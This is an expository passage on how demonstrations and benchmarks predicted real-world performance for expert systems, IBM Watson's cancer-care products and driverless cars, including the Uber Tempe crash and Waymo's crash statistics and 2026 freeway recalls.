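DARPA wanted expert systems partly because war is unpredictable. Its plan describes a radar that was supposed to track aircraft automatically. Four enemy aircraft flew in close together, then split off in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost them all, and programmers took several days to correct it. DARPA expected expert systems to adapt more easily because people could change their rules quickly. But somebody still has to discover which rule is missing, and until then an expert system can fail in much the same way.

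MYCIN had this weakness. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told it that a sample from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the liquid around a baby in the womb, and MYCIN accepted this. McCarthy (1996) gives a more worrying example. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

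This is *brittleness*, where a system performs well within a narrow range of cases and fails suddenly just outside it. MYCIN could give sound advice on meningitis and dangerous advice on cholera without indicating any difference between them, because it could not detect that cholera was outside its competence.

McCarthy adds that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. In a hospital, the user's common sense may therefore make up for what the program doesn't know. A pilot in combat has far less time to notice that advice is absurd, and DARPA wanted the Pilot's Associate because pilots already had more information than they could handle.

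### Was there a general method?

Schwartz had doubted expert systems before he controlled their funding. In a 1987 encyclopaedia article, which Roland and Shiman quote, he argued that AI had yet to find general principles by which a system could organise itself. He thought expert systems worked because people had narrowed the problem and programmed cleverly for it. Progress might therefore require many separate programs, each imitating a particular kind of reasoning. On this view, MYCIN and XCON were two good programs, and the people building a system for the cockpit would have to start almost from scratch.

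McCarthy also thought expert systems were limited, but for a different reason. In *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he takes Schwartz to be blaming *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. McCarthy believed the main problem was that the programs' vocabulary was too narrow to express the common sense and specialised knowledge they needed. If he was right, a faster MYCIN would still have given the same bad advice about the cholera patient.

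EMYCIN is a good test of Schwartz's argument because the same engine worked in other fields. Researchers used it to build PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, and other systems for blood-clotting disorders, engineering, electronics and tax advice. PUFF could take its data directly from medical instruments, which spared doctors some of the typing that had made MYCIN so tedious. Several of these systems were only prototypes, but their builders didn't have to write a new engine each time, so the method wasn't limited to one-off programs.

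The method carried over to problems with the same structure as diagnosis. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that EMYCIN suited tasks in which the program analyzes one fixed set of data and chooses from a prewritten list of answers. Interpreting a lung-function test fits well because the readings don't change during the analysis and doctors know the likely disorders. Other tasks didn't fit, even within medicine. MYCIN itself needed special procedures to put together a course of drugs, and its builders abandoned the EMYCIN approach when they built two later programs, one that monitored patients and one that managed cancer treatment.

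DARPA mostly wanted systems for monitoring and planning. A pilot's situation changes from second to second, and nobody can list every escape from an attack in advance. XCON constructed its answers instead of choosing them from a list, but it used a known set of parts and didn't have to account for an enemy's actions. DARPA and its contractors understood that the existing shells weren't enough, so their contracts called for many new abilities. But the successes in diagnosis were little evidence that anyone knew how to provide them.

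## What happened when IBM took Watson from a quiz show to cancer care?

On 14 January 2011, IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown, New York. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that the audience included company executives and major clients. The match aired a month later. Within two years, IBM was working on cancer treatment with two hospitals. One spent about $62 million on a system that never went into clinical use. The other helped create a product that hospitals on five continents signed up for, although nobody had shown that it helped patients.

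### How Watson answered a question

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants hear a clue and the first to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer wins the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses it. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains the system with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974".

Watson first identified the kind of answer the clue required. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, and drew several hundred candidate answers from the results. A quick filter cut these to about 100. Watson then searched again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate to the words of the clue to find passages that supported it.

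More than 50 programs then scored the evidence. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A program that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score, because both names appear in the sentence. Another program compared the grammar of the clue with that of the passage and gave a higher score to Nixon, who received the pardon. Watson combined the scores into a confidence figure for each candidate, using weights it had learned from old questions with known answers. It pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best candidate was high enough.

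The rules of the game suggest how high that is. If a clue is worth v dollars and the chance of being right is p, the average gain from answering is

p × v − (1 − p) × v = (2p − 1) × v

This is positive whenever p is above one half, though Watson also took the state of the game into account.

In tests on more than 2,000 past clues it hadn't seen, the 2010 version of Watson answered the 70% it was most confident about and got about 85% of those right. If it had answered every clue, it would have got closer to 70% right. These tests are better evidence of Watson's ability than the televised match. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that a handful of games, in which one large bet can decide the winner, would prove little.

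### Why the game suited the method

Nearly every clue had one short answer, usually a fact already written down somewhere. Decades of old programmes supplied thousands of clues for training. IBM and the producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions. Watson could stay silent when unsure, and it lost only points when it was wrong. *Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012), a presentation by one of IBM's medical scientists, acknowledges that the game had shaped the system. Watson worked only in English and from a fixed collection of texts, and it needed past questions and answers to learn from.

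Within those limits, the method carried over to new material. In 2008 the team tried Watson on questions from TREC, a series of public tests for search and question-answering systems, and it got about 35% right. The team then spent a few weeks adding components built for TREC and retraining the weights. After that, Watson got more than 60% right, beating two systems designed for the test. Ferrucci and colleagues describe this as just one experiment, but it did test whether the method could transfer. It also showed that people had to adapt the system, using questions from the new setting whose answers were already known. TREC, like the quiz, consisted of short factual questions.

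### From trivia to medicine

IBM was already planning to use Watson in medicine before the match. The 2010 paper lists health care among the possible uses and reports that work on adapting the system had begun. The victory brought that plan a large audience. In IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, a physician at the Cleveland Clinic says he had been rooting for Watson and knew the world was changing.

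In May 2011, Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* said that diagnosing an illness "isn’t really that much different from answering a trivia question". In a demonstration, Watson received a patient's details one at a time, including blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut. Its leading diagnosis changed from uveitis (an inflammation of the eye) to Behçet's disease and then to Lyme disease, with 73% confidence.

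In the quiz, 73% would have been plenty. In medicine the sums are different, because a wrong decision may do far more harm than a right one does good. If a right decision gains G and a wrong one loses L, acting on it is worthwhile only when

p > L / (G + L)

In *Jeopardy!*, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one wins, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If a wrong treatment does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%. Watson was supposed to offer doctors a list of possibilities and leave the decision to them, which makes a mistake less dangerous if the doctor can spot it.

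IBM's researchers described the adaptation in a paper called *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!*, which appeared online in 2012 and in print in 2013. Slides by a physician who helped train the system, published by NIST, the American standards institute, list three kinds of change:

- *Content*: medical textbooks, journals and guidelines joined the collection of texts.
- *Training*: Watson learned new weights from 5,000 medical questions with known answers.
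- *Functions*: engineers added programs that could recognise medical terms and weigh medical evidence.

The 5,000 questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, a contest for medical trainees much like *Jeopardy!*. One was which gene's mutations cause a certain inherited bowel disease. The researchers then tested Watson on 188 other questions and counted how often the right answer was among its top ten. The changes raised that share from 49% to 77%.

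That is a clear improvement, but it was measured on another quiz. William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, reviewed the paper in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine*. He objected that it did not compare Watson with any other search system. When he typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the right answer came up at the top each time. The researchers also had not tested whether doctors learned anything new from Watson or changed a decision because of it.

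Patients' records were much harder for Watson to use than textbooks. According to the NIST slides, the Watson team was surprised by how primitive electronic records were in 2011. Doctors used inconsistent abbreviations, and they added items to patients' problem lists but seldom removed any, so some lists contradicted themselves. Watson also could not represent symptoms that changed over time. Barborak, Buchanan and colleagues at IBM later built a separate system, WatsonPaths, for questions that describe a whole patient. It broke the description into pieces, asked Watson a series of smaller questions and combined the answers. This improved accuracy, but the test used practice questions for medical exams, not patients' records.

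### The MD Anderson project

In June 2012 the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed a contract with IBM for a system called the Oncology Expert Advisor. The system was meant to read patients' records and the medical literature, and to advise cancer doctors elsewhere so that their patients received the same standard of care as patients at MD Anderson.

The university later audited the project, and CIO, a magazine for technology managers, reported the findings. The hospital had paid almost $40 million to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultants PwC, nearly all of it without the board's approval. It had extended IBM's contract 12 times. The advisor at first covered one group of blood disorders related to leukaemia. After eight months the project expanded to include five kinds of leukaemia, and two years later it added lung cancer. In 2016 the hospital changed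 its records software, and nobody adapted the advisor to the new system. IBM stopped supporting the advisor that September.

By then no other hospital had tried the advisor, although *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that PwC's contract had provided for pilots elsewhere. IBM and the university agreed that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

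The auditors examined purchasing and contracts and said explicitly that they had formed no opinion on Watson's scientific basis or how well it worked, although people often cite the audit as proof that Watson failed at medicine. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, Lynda Chin, who had run the project until 2015, called it "a success technically" and said that goals naturally shift in research. IBM argued in its defence, quoted by Best Practice AI from *Forbes*, that the advisor agreed with experts 90% of the time and could probably have gone into use. This is hard to reconcile with what IBM had agreed with the university. Without pilots elsewhere, there was also no evidence of how the advisor would perform in the community hospitals that were supposed to benefit.

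Chin described technical problems unrelated to purchasing. In *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American, she said that teaching a machine to read medical records was much harder than anyone expected. Her team also lacked data, since even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which small groups responded to which treatment.

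### Training Watson for Oncology

IBM's other partner was the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Their product, Watson for Oncology, was separate from the MD Anderson system and did go on sale. It cost between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on what else the hospital bought. A doctor or nurse entered the patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The program then showed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments that were not recommended in red.

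STAT's reporters watched three Sloan Kettering doctors and five IBM engineers prepare Watson for bladder cancer. For each clinical situation, the doctors decided which colour to give each treatment. Sometimes good trials settled the choice. But the doctors also had to choose colours for patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, where there was little evidence for any treatment.

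The program's recommendations followed from its trainers' preferences, not from data on how long patients had lived after each treatment. It searched the medical literature only for articles to show beside a recommendation. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this reliance on the trainers' judgment "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that, where trials were lacking, his colleagues' long experience was the next best thing. That is a reasonable argument for a hospital with no specialist in a rare cancer. But some customers misunderstood what they were getting. The head of chest cancer care at a Florida hospital, for example, told patients that Watson gave them "a worldwide consultation".

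### Reports of unsafe advice

In the summer of 2017 Andrew Norden, the deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, gave two internal presentations on the product's problems. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes them. Customers and IBM's medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one case, the program recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warns against giving it to patients with severe bleeding.

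Norden largely blamed Watson's training. Sloan Kettering's doctors had made up the cases it was trained on, with one or two doctors responsible for each type of cancer. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had used statistics to work out how many Watson needed. Meanwhile, IBM executives were telling customers that Watson had learned from real patients' data.

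Using invented cases may be reasonable. Sloan Kettering said the project had started with real records, but these showed what doctors had prescribed years earlier, and standards of care had since changed. Invented cases could also cover a wider range of treatments. Experts who spoke to STAT accepted that such cases might work if they resembled real patients, which somebody would have to check.

Sloan Kettering believed that the bevacizumab advice came up in testing, not in the care of a real patient. The documents mention no harm to anyone, and Morris (2018), in *Fortune*, says there was none, which slightly overstates the evidence. A specialist at most hospitals would probably have rejected dangerous advice, but IBM had completed no study of patient outcomes, so some harm could have gone unnoticed. One hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed the program nearly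 every time. They may have gained the most from it, but they were also the least able to notice a mistake.

IBM told *Fortune* that STAT's report was not "an accurate or timely representation". It told STAT that it had issued 11 new versions of the program in the previous year, partly in response to customers, and had added national treatment guidelines. By then, 230 hospitals used the program, which covered 13 cancers.

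### How often Watson agreed with doctors

Most research on the product measured *concordance*, the share of patients for whom Watson and the doctors agreed. The doctors were usually a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to discuss each case. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from India, Thailand and China.

| Country | Breast | Lung | Colon | Rectal | Stomach |
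| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% | 93% | – |
| Thailand (new cases, 2017 study) | 72% | 87% | 95% | 76% | 71% |
| China | 79% | 97% | – | – | – |

*Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports that Watson's recommendations matched those of doctors in Shanghai for 91% of 250 patients with bowel cancer, but for only 72% of those with stage II rectal cancer. At a Danish hospital, the overall figure was about 33%. Doctors there thought the program relied too much on American studies, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

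Some disagreements between Watson and local doctors had little to do with medical knowledge. In China the main reason was cost. In South Korea, national insurance didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Sloan Kettering's preferences suited hospitals with similar guidelines and budgets, so a high rate of agreement in one country was weak evidence that Watson would match doctors' choices in another.

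The scoring was also generous. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, describe three levels of advice, "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended". Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted the doctors' choice as agreement if it fell in either of the first two levels. A program that lists several acceptable treatments will often include the one the doctors chose. Such scoring can raise the agreement rate substantially. For a different program, the Lung Cancer Assistant, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a rate of 57% on exact matches and 79% with partial matches included.

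STAT found in 2017 that all but one of the studies had IBM staff among the authors or came from a paying customer. Norden said in his presentation that the studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

### Why agreement doesn't measure benefit

Suppose Watson recommends the same treatment as the doctors for 900 of 1,000 patients. For those 900, the program changes nothing, except perhaps how long the decision takes. Any effect on health has to come from the other 100. Watson's choice might be better for 70 of them and worse for 30, or the other way round, and the agreement rate would be 90% either way. If the doctors ignore Watson whenever its recommendation differs from theirs, it doesn't affect treatment at all.

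High agreement between Watson and a hospital's doctors may even mean the hospital has little use for the program. A cancer specialist in Florida said it told him nothing he didn't already know. Where doctors simply follow Watson's advice, as in Mongolia, agreement is close to 100% whether the advice is good or bad.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, came closer to testing whether Watson helped patients by relating agreement to the prognosis of Chinese patients with stomach cancer. But doctors and Watson may agree more often on straightforward cases, and those patients may do better anyway. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar patients whose doctors did and didn't have the program, ideally assigning the program at random. MYCIN's 1979 trial didn't measure outcomes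 either, but it at least had outside specialists judge the advice without knowing that a computer had written some of it.

Norden told STAT's reporters that IBM shouldn't have had to run a clinical trial before selling the product, and pointed out that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor. The benefit of a parachute is obvious because almost everyone who jumps from an aeroplane without one dies. Cancer patients already had doctors who chose treatments for them, and it was not at all clear whether Watson improved on those choices. In his internal presentation, Norden gave a different reason for avoiding a rigorous study, saying it could be "embarrassing at best" now that IBM was selling the program around the world.

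### How much of the quiz system was in the cancer product?

Some of Watson's quiz-show abilities were relevant to cancer care. Watson for Oncology could find relevant articles and extract facts from patients' records, though a clinician had to check those facts. Both tasks draw on the kind of language processing and search that Watson had used in the quiz.

On *Jeopardy!*, Watson found candidate answers in its texts and chose among them based on the evidence. In the cancer product, Sloan Kettering's doctors decided which treatments to prefer, and the program looked up articles to go with them, so the articles might not support the treatment it recommended. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, found that Watson sometimes recommended drugs called taxanes for patients whose breast cancer hadn't reached the lymph nodes, while citing a study of patients whose cancer had.

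The cancer product resembled MYCIN, an expert system, in that both relied on what a few specialists had taught them. STAT compared it instead to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, which is unfair because no doctor was secretly answering the questions. Slides from NIST had presented Watson's method as the solution to the brittleness of expert systems, but little more than the name carried over to the part of the product that mattered most to patients. The quiz victory, though impressive, therefore provided almost no evidence about the quality of the cancer advice.

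## What did driverless-car demonstrations show about public roads?

Watson's quiz and its cancer advice were plainly different tasks. A driverless car's task seems to be the same on a test track as in a city, since in both places it must follow the road and avoid hitting anything. Its demonstrations should therefore be better evidence, but whether they are depends on which features of city driving the organisers left out.

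### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) in DARPA's 1983 plan was supposed to lead to an unmanned scout that could cross a minefield. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA's director wanted applications like this partly so that politicians could see what they were paying for.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, a fibreglass box about three metres high on eight wheels. Roland and Shiman describe three programs that it used to follow a road. The first found the edges of the road in a video picture and calculated a line of points midway between them. The second compared this line with earlier ones, rejected it if it looked unreliable, and estimated a path. The third compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and corrected the steering.

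In late 1984 DARPA added a demonstration for the following May, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The vehicle had to drive a kilometre along a fairly straight paved road near Denver. If its vision failed, it could navigate by compass and odometers for up to a quarter of the way. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, which is slower than most people walk, and used its vision for 870 of those metres. DARPA claimed that this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before.

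The run showed that a computer could steer by camera on that road, but the same software might fail there on another day. It could distinguish the tarmac from the dirt on either side until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the tarmac. It was also confused by tree shadows, repaired patches of road, and the low autumn sun glittering off polished pebbles in the surface. All of these distribution shifts occurred on the vehicle builder's own test site.

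Researchers at the University of Maryland supplied the road-following programs. Their first worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself. Its replacement was fast because it assumed that the ground was perfectly flat, but it was rather inaccurate and didn't work on hills. A third could handle hills but not curves, and a fourth could handle both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

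Martin Marietta had to pass another demonstration every few months, and a public failure could have hurt DARPA's whole computing programme. Martin Marietta's engineers therefore concentrated on whatever the next milestone required. One observer worried that they were taking shortcuts, citing the flat-ground program. Another contractor's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the contractor couldn't even test it in a car park. University researchers were supposed to try out riskier ideas on the vehicle, but Martin Marietta's engineers were usually too busy rehearsing. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration.

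Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University persuaded DARPA to fund their own van, Navlab, and deliberately drove it in bad light and over rough ground. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second, which would have made a poor public demonstration but helped the researchers find out what went wrong. Meanwhile the ALV improved, and in November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic dustbins. A review panel visited the next day. One member, Takeo Kanade, called the programme "too much demo-driven". He was from Carnegie Mellon, which had a rival vehicle to promote, but Roland and Shiman largely agree with him. DARPA cancelled the ALV in April 1988.

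The Carnegie Mellon team had no general solution either. In 1991 its researchers still held that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, and that engineers had to fit each system to particular conditions.

### The Urban Challenge

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in the 2000s with a series of races. In 2004 no entrant got more than about 12 kilometres into a course across the Mojave Desert. In 2005 five vehicles finished a desert course of about 212 kilometres. Neither race involved ordinary traffic, so on 3 November 2007 DARPA held the Urban Challenge on the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California.

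Eleven driverless vehicles took part, along with about 50 cars driven by people. The driverless vehicles had about six hours to complete roughly 60 miles of errands while obeying California's traffic laws. They had to merge, park, overtake stationary cars and take turns at junctions. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won. Two other driverless vehicles collided at low speed, and both carried on.

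The site had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The public couldn't drive there, speeds were low, and the organisers could stop any robot by radio. They also gave the teams a digital map beforehand with the stop signs marked, so a robot didn't have to recognise a stop sign to obey it.

This was a much better test than the ALV's runs. DARPA, not the builders, chose the course, and no team could rehearse what the other cars would do. The test also exposed a problem nobody had planned, when a giant television screen for the spectators interfered with Boss's satellite positioning just before the start and someone had to turn it off.

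The race also led fairly directly to commercial work. Google began its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had come second, and recruited Chris Urmson, who had directed the technical work on Boss. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. Uber, the taxi-hailing company, hired dozens of people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre in 2015. Investors had good reason to be encouraged, since six robots had driven for hours among moving cars, but the race had not shown them how such a robot would behave around someone on foot.

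### Tesla's video

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of one of its cars driving from a house to its offices in Palo Alto. A man sat in the driver's seat with his hands off the wheel. According to the opening caption, he was there only for legal reasons and "the car is driving itself". At about the same time, Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving, and began selling the future software as an option.

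Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in July 2022 about how the video was made, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters reported his testimony the following January. The car had followed a route chosen in advance, using a three-dimensional map that customers' cars didn't have. Drivers had taken over during practice runs. When the team tried to show a car parking itself with nobody inside, it hit a fence. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could use in 2016.

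Tesla also had to report its tests to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). For the year to November 2016, it reported 550 miles of autonomous driving on the state's roads and 182 disengagements, or about one every three miles. A disengagement is an occasion when the driver took over or the system handed back control. To illustrate, if disengagements occurred at random at that rate, a nine-mile trip would have about a 5% chance of avoiding them, and a film crew would need about 20 attempts on average to record a clean one. A viewer can therefore learn little from one successful drive without knowing how many attempts came before it.

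Elluswamy's description would have been an acceptable caption, because a car that completes a mapped route once shows that engineers may be able to build something better. But Tesla's caption was about the car in the video, and buyers could easily think it described what they would soon own. Tesla didn't start carrying passengers in robotaxis until June 2025, in a small part of Austin, and at first it kept an employee in the passenger seat.

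### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had done.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
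| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was likely and started a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

The sensors had worked. At 5.6 seconds the car was roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles an hour. A car at that speed can stop in about 30 metres on a dry road once the brakes engage.

Uber's software detected Herzberg, but whenever it changed its classification of an object, it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict the object's path. Each time it reclassified her, it therefore treated her as something that had just appeared. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from marked crossings. When it finally detected the danger, it waited a second before acting. Uber had added this delay because false alarms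 were making its cars brake unnecessarily.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing little to keep its operators attentive. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A better safety system might have saved Herzberg even with the same faulty software.

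Uber's software failed to handle a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk, which is ordinary in any city. The most famous demonstration of urban driving, a race held ten years earlier, had left that situation out. It would be unreasonable to blame the race for Uber's failure, because Uber had been testing on public streets for well over a year and had plenty of chances to discover that people cross wherever they like.

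### Waymo and the operational design domain

Like other companies in the field, Waymo specifies an *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work, and it has mostly avoided claiming that its cars can drive anywhere. A company can then collect evidence inside the domain before extending it. This is a practical answer to the difficulty the Carnegie Mellon researchers described in 1991, because engineers only have to make the system work in the listed conditions.

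Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and later added other cities, according to Police1. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that before 21 November 2025, Waymo could operate in California on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mainly within the city limits of Los Angeles. The DMV approved a larger domain that day. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with another state regulator, mentions a new type of vehicle and new areas that include San Diego and Sacramento.

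Waymo also began taking passengers on California's freeways that month, after years of driving on them with no paying customers. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that a year later the company allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

Each extension still requires reasoning from one setting to another. Years of driving in San Francisco are far better evidence about San Diego than a desert race, since both cities have pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. They are weaker evidence about freeways, which have few of these and where traffic moves faster.

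### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places, or about 180 instead of more than 1,000. For crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymo's estimate is 95% fewer, or about three instead of 58.

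American companies have to report crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo takes its crash data from those reports and counts every crash, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of the distance people drive in the same counties. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts tend to have more crashes.

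| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The reduction is large in every city, but the overall 82% depends on the mix of cities where Waymo drove. In Los Angeles alone, the reduction was 65%.

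The reduction in crashes also varied by type. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions and 93% fewer with pedestrians. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only 48%.

Some of the limits are in the human figures. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. The human drivers also include drunk people and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Including them makes sense for judging how Waymo affects current road safety, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, though human crash rates are higher late at night.

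Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers, and published the data so that others can check it. An independent study covering about 50 million miles offers some support. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles come from systems it no longer uses. He adds that remote staff can help a car that gets stuck. The record therefore covers a series of systems that could get human help, and the next version could be better or worse.

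Even so, this is far stronger evidence than any demonstration, because it comes from paying passengers' trips on public roads and Waymo couldn't choose only the days that went well. There may still be too few miles to conclude much about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. The human figures also exclude freeways, so the comparison offers no evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there.

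### Closed lanes on the freeway

In May 2026, six months after it began carrying passengers on California freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips because several cars had driven into sections closed for construction. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo's recall report the following month described more than a dozen such cases. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the trips from late July.

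Waymo's driverless cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to use the shoulder to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

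On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in every state. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

By 30 November Waymo had issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other was for a problem with closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a fix for that one and had stopped its cars from using freeways in the meantime.

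These incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated". But the DMV was more worried that earlier changes hadn't prevented them. A car that enters a work zone may encounter people on foot who reasonably expect no traffic there.

Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software after some had failed to stop for school buses on ordinary streets. In November 2026, NHTSA was investigating reports that the violations had continued (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). These streets were well inside the cars' operational design domain, which can specify the roads, speeds and weather in which they will drive, but not everything they will meet there.

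### Why a good average can hide a bad failure

An overall crash rate is an average over all the situations a car encounters. In the notation used earlier for a system's performance,

crash rate = Σ p(x) · r(x)

where p(x) is the share of miles driven in situation x and r(x) is the crash rate in that situation. When p(x) is tiny, r(x) can be terrible without making much difference to the total.

Suppose that one mile in every 10,000 involves some awkward situation, and that Waymo's cars have injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate. Of 271.3 million miles, about 27,000 would involve that situation, and the cars would have about ten injury crashes on those miles. Adding those to the roughly 180 that Waymo's figures imply would lower its overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 81%. The average would still look excellent despite the high risk in that situation.

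The real incidents had even less effect on the average because they injured nobody. An injury count doesn't include a car that drives through an empty part of a work zone, although the same mistake might kill someone on another night. Regulators therefore have good reason to look at dangerous mistakes as well as crashes.

Opening a new kind of road also changes how often cars encounter different situations. Some that were rare or absent on city streets become more common, and the old average contains little information about them. If Waymo had offered ten times as many freeway trips, its cars would presumably have encountered about ten times as many closed lanes.

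When cars share software, a fault in it can lead several of them to make the same mistake. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may still read it correctly, but on 5 November three of Waymo's cars entered the same closure. A successful correction also reaches every car, which may be why the fault with police hand signals was fixed before the recall. But engineers first have to find a correction that works, and their earlier attempts with construction zones and school buses don't seem to have been enough.

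None of this proves that Waymo is worse than people at dealing with closed freeway lanes. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, sometimes at high speed or drunk. A fair comparison would need the number of closures that Waymo's cars encountered and the number they entered, along with the same figures for human drivers. Before California lifts the restriction, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the freeway.

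## How well have military trials predicted performance in the field?

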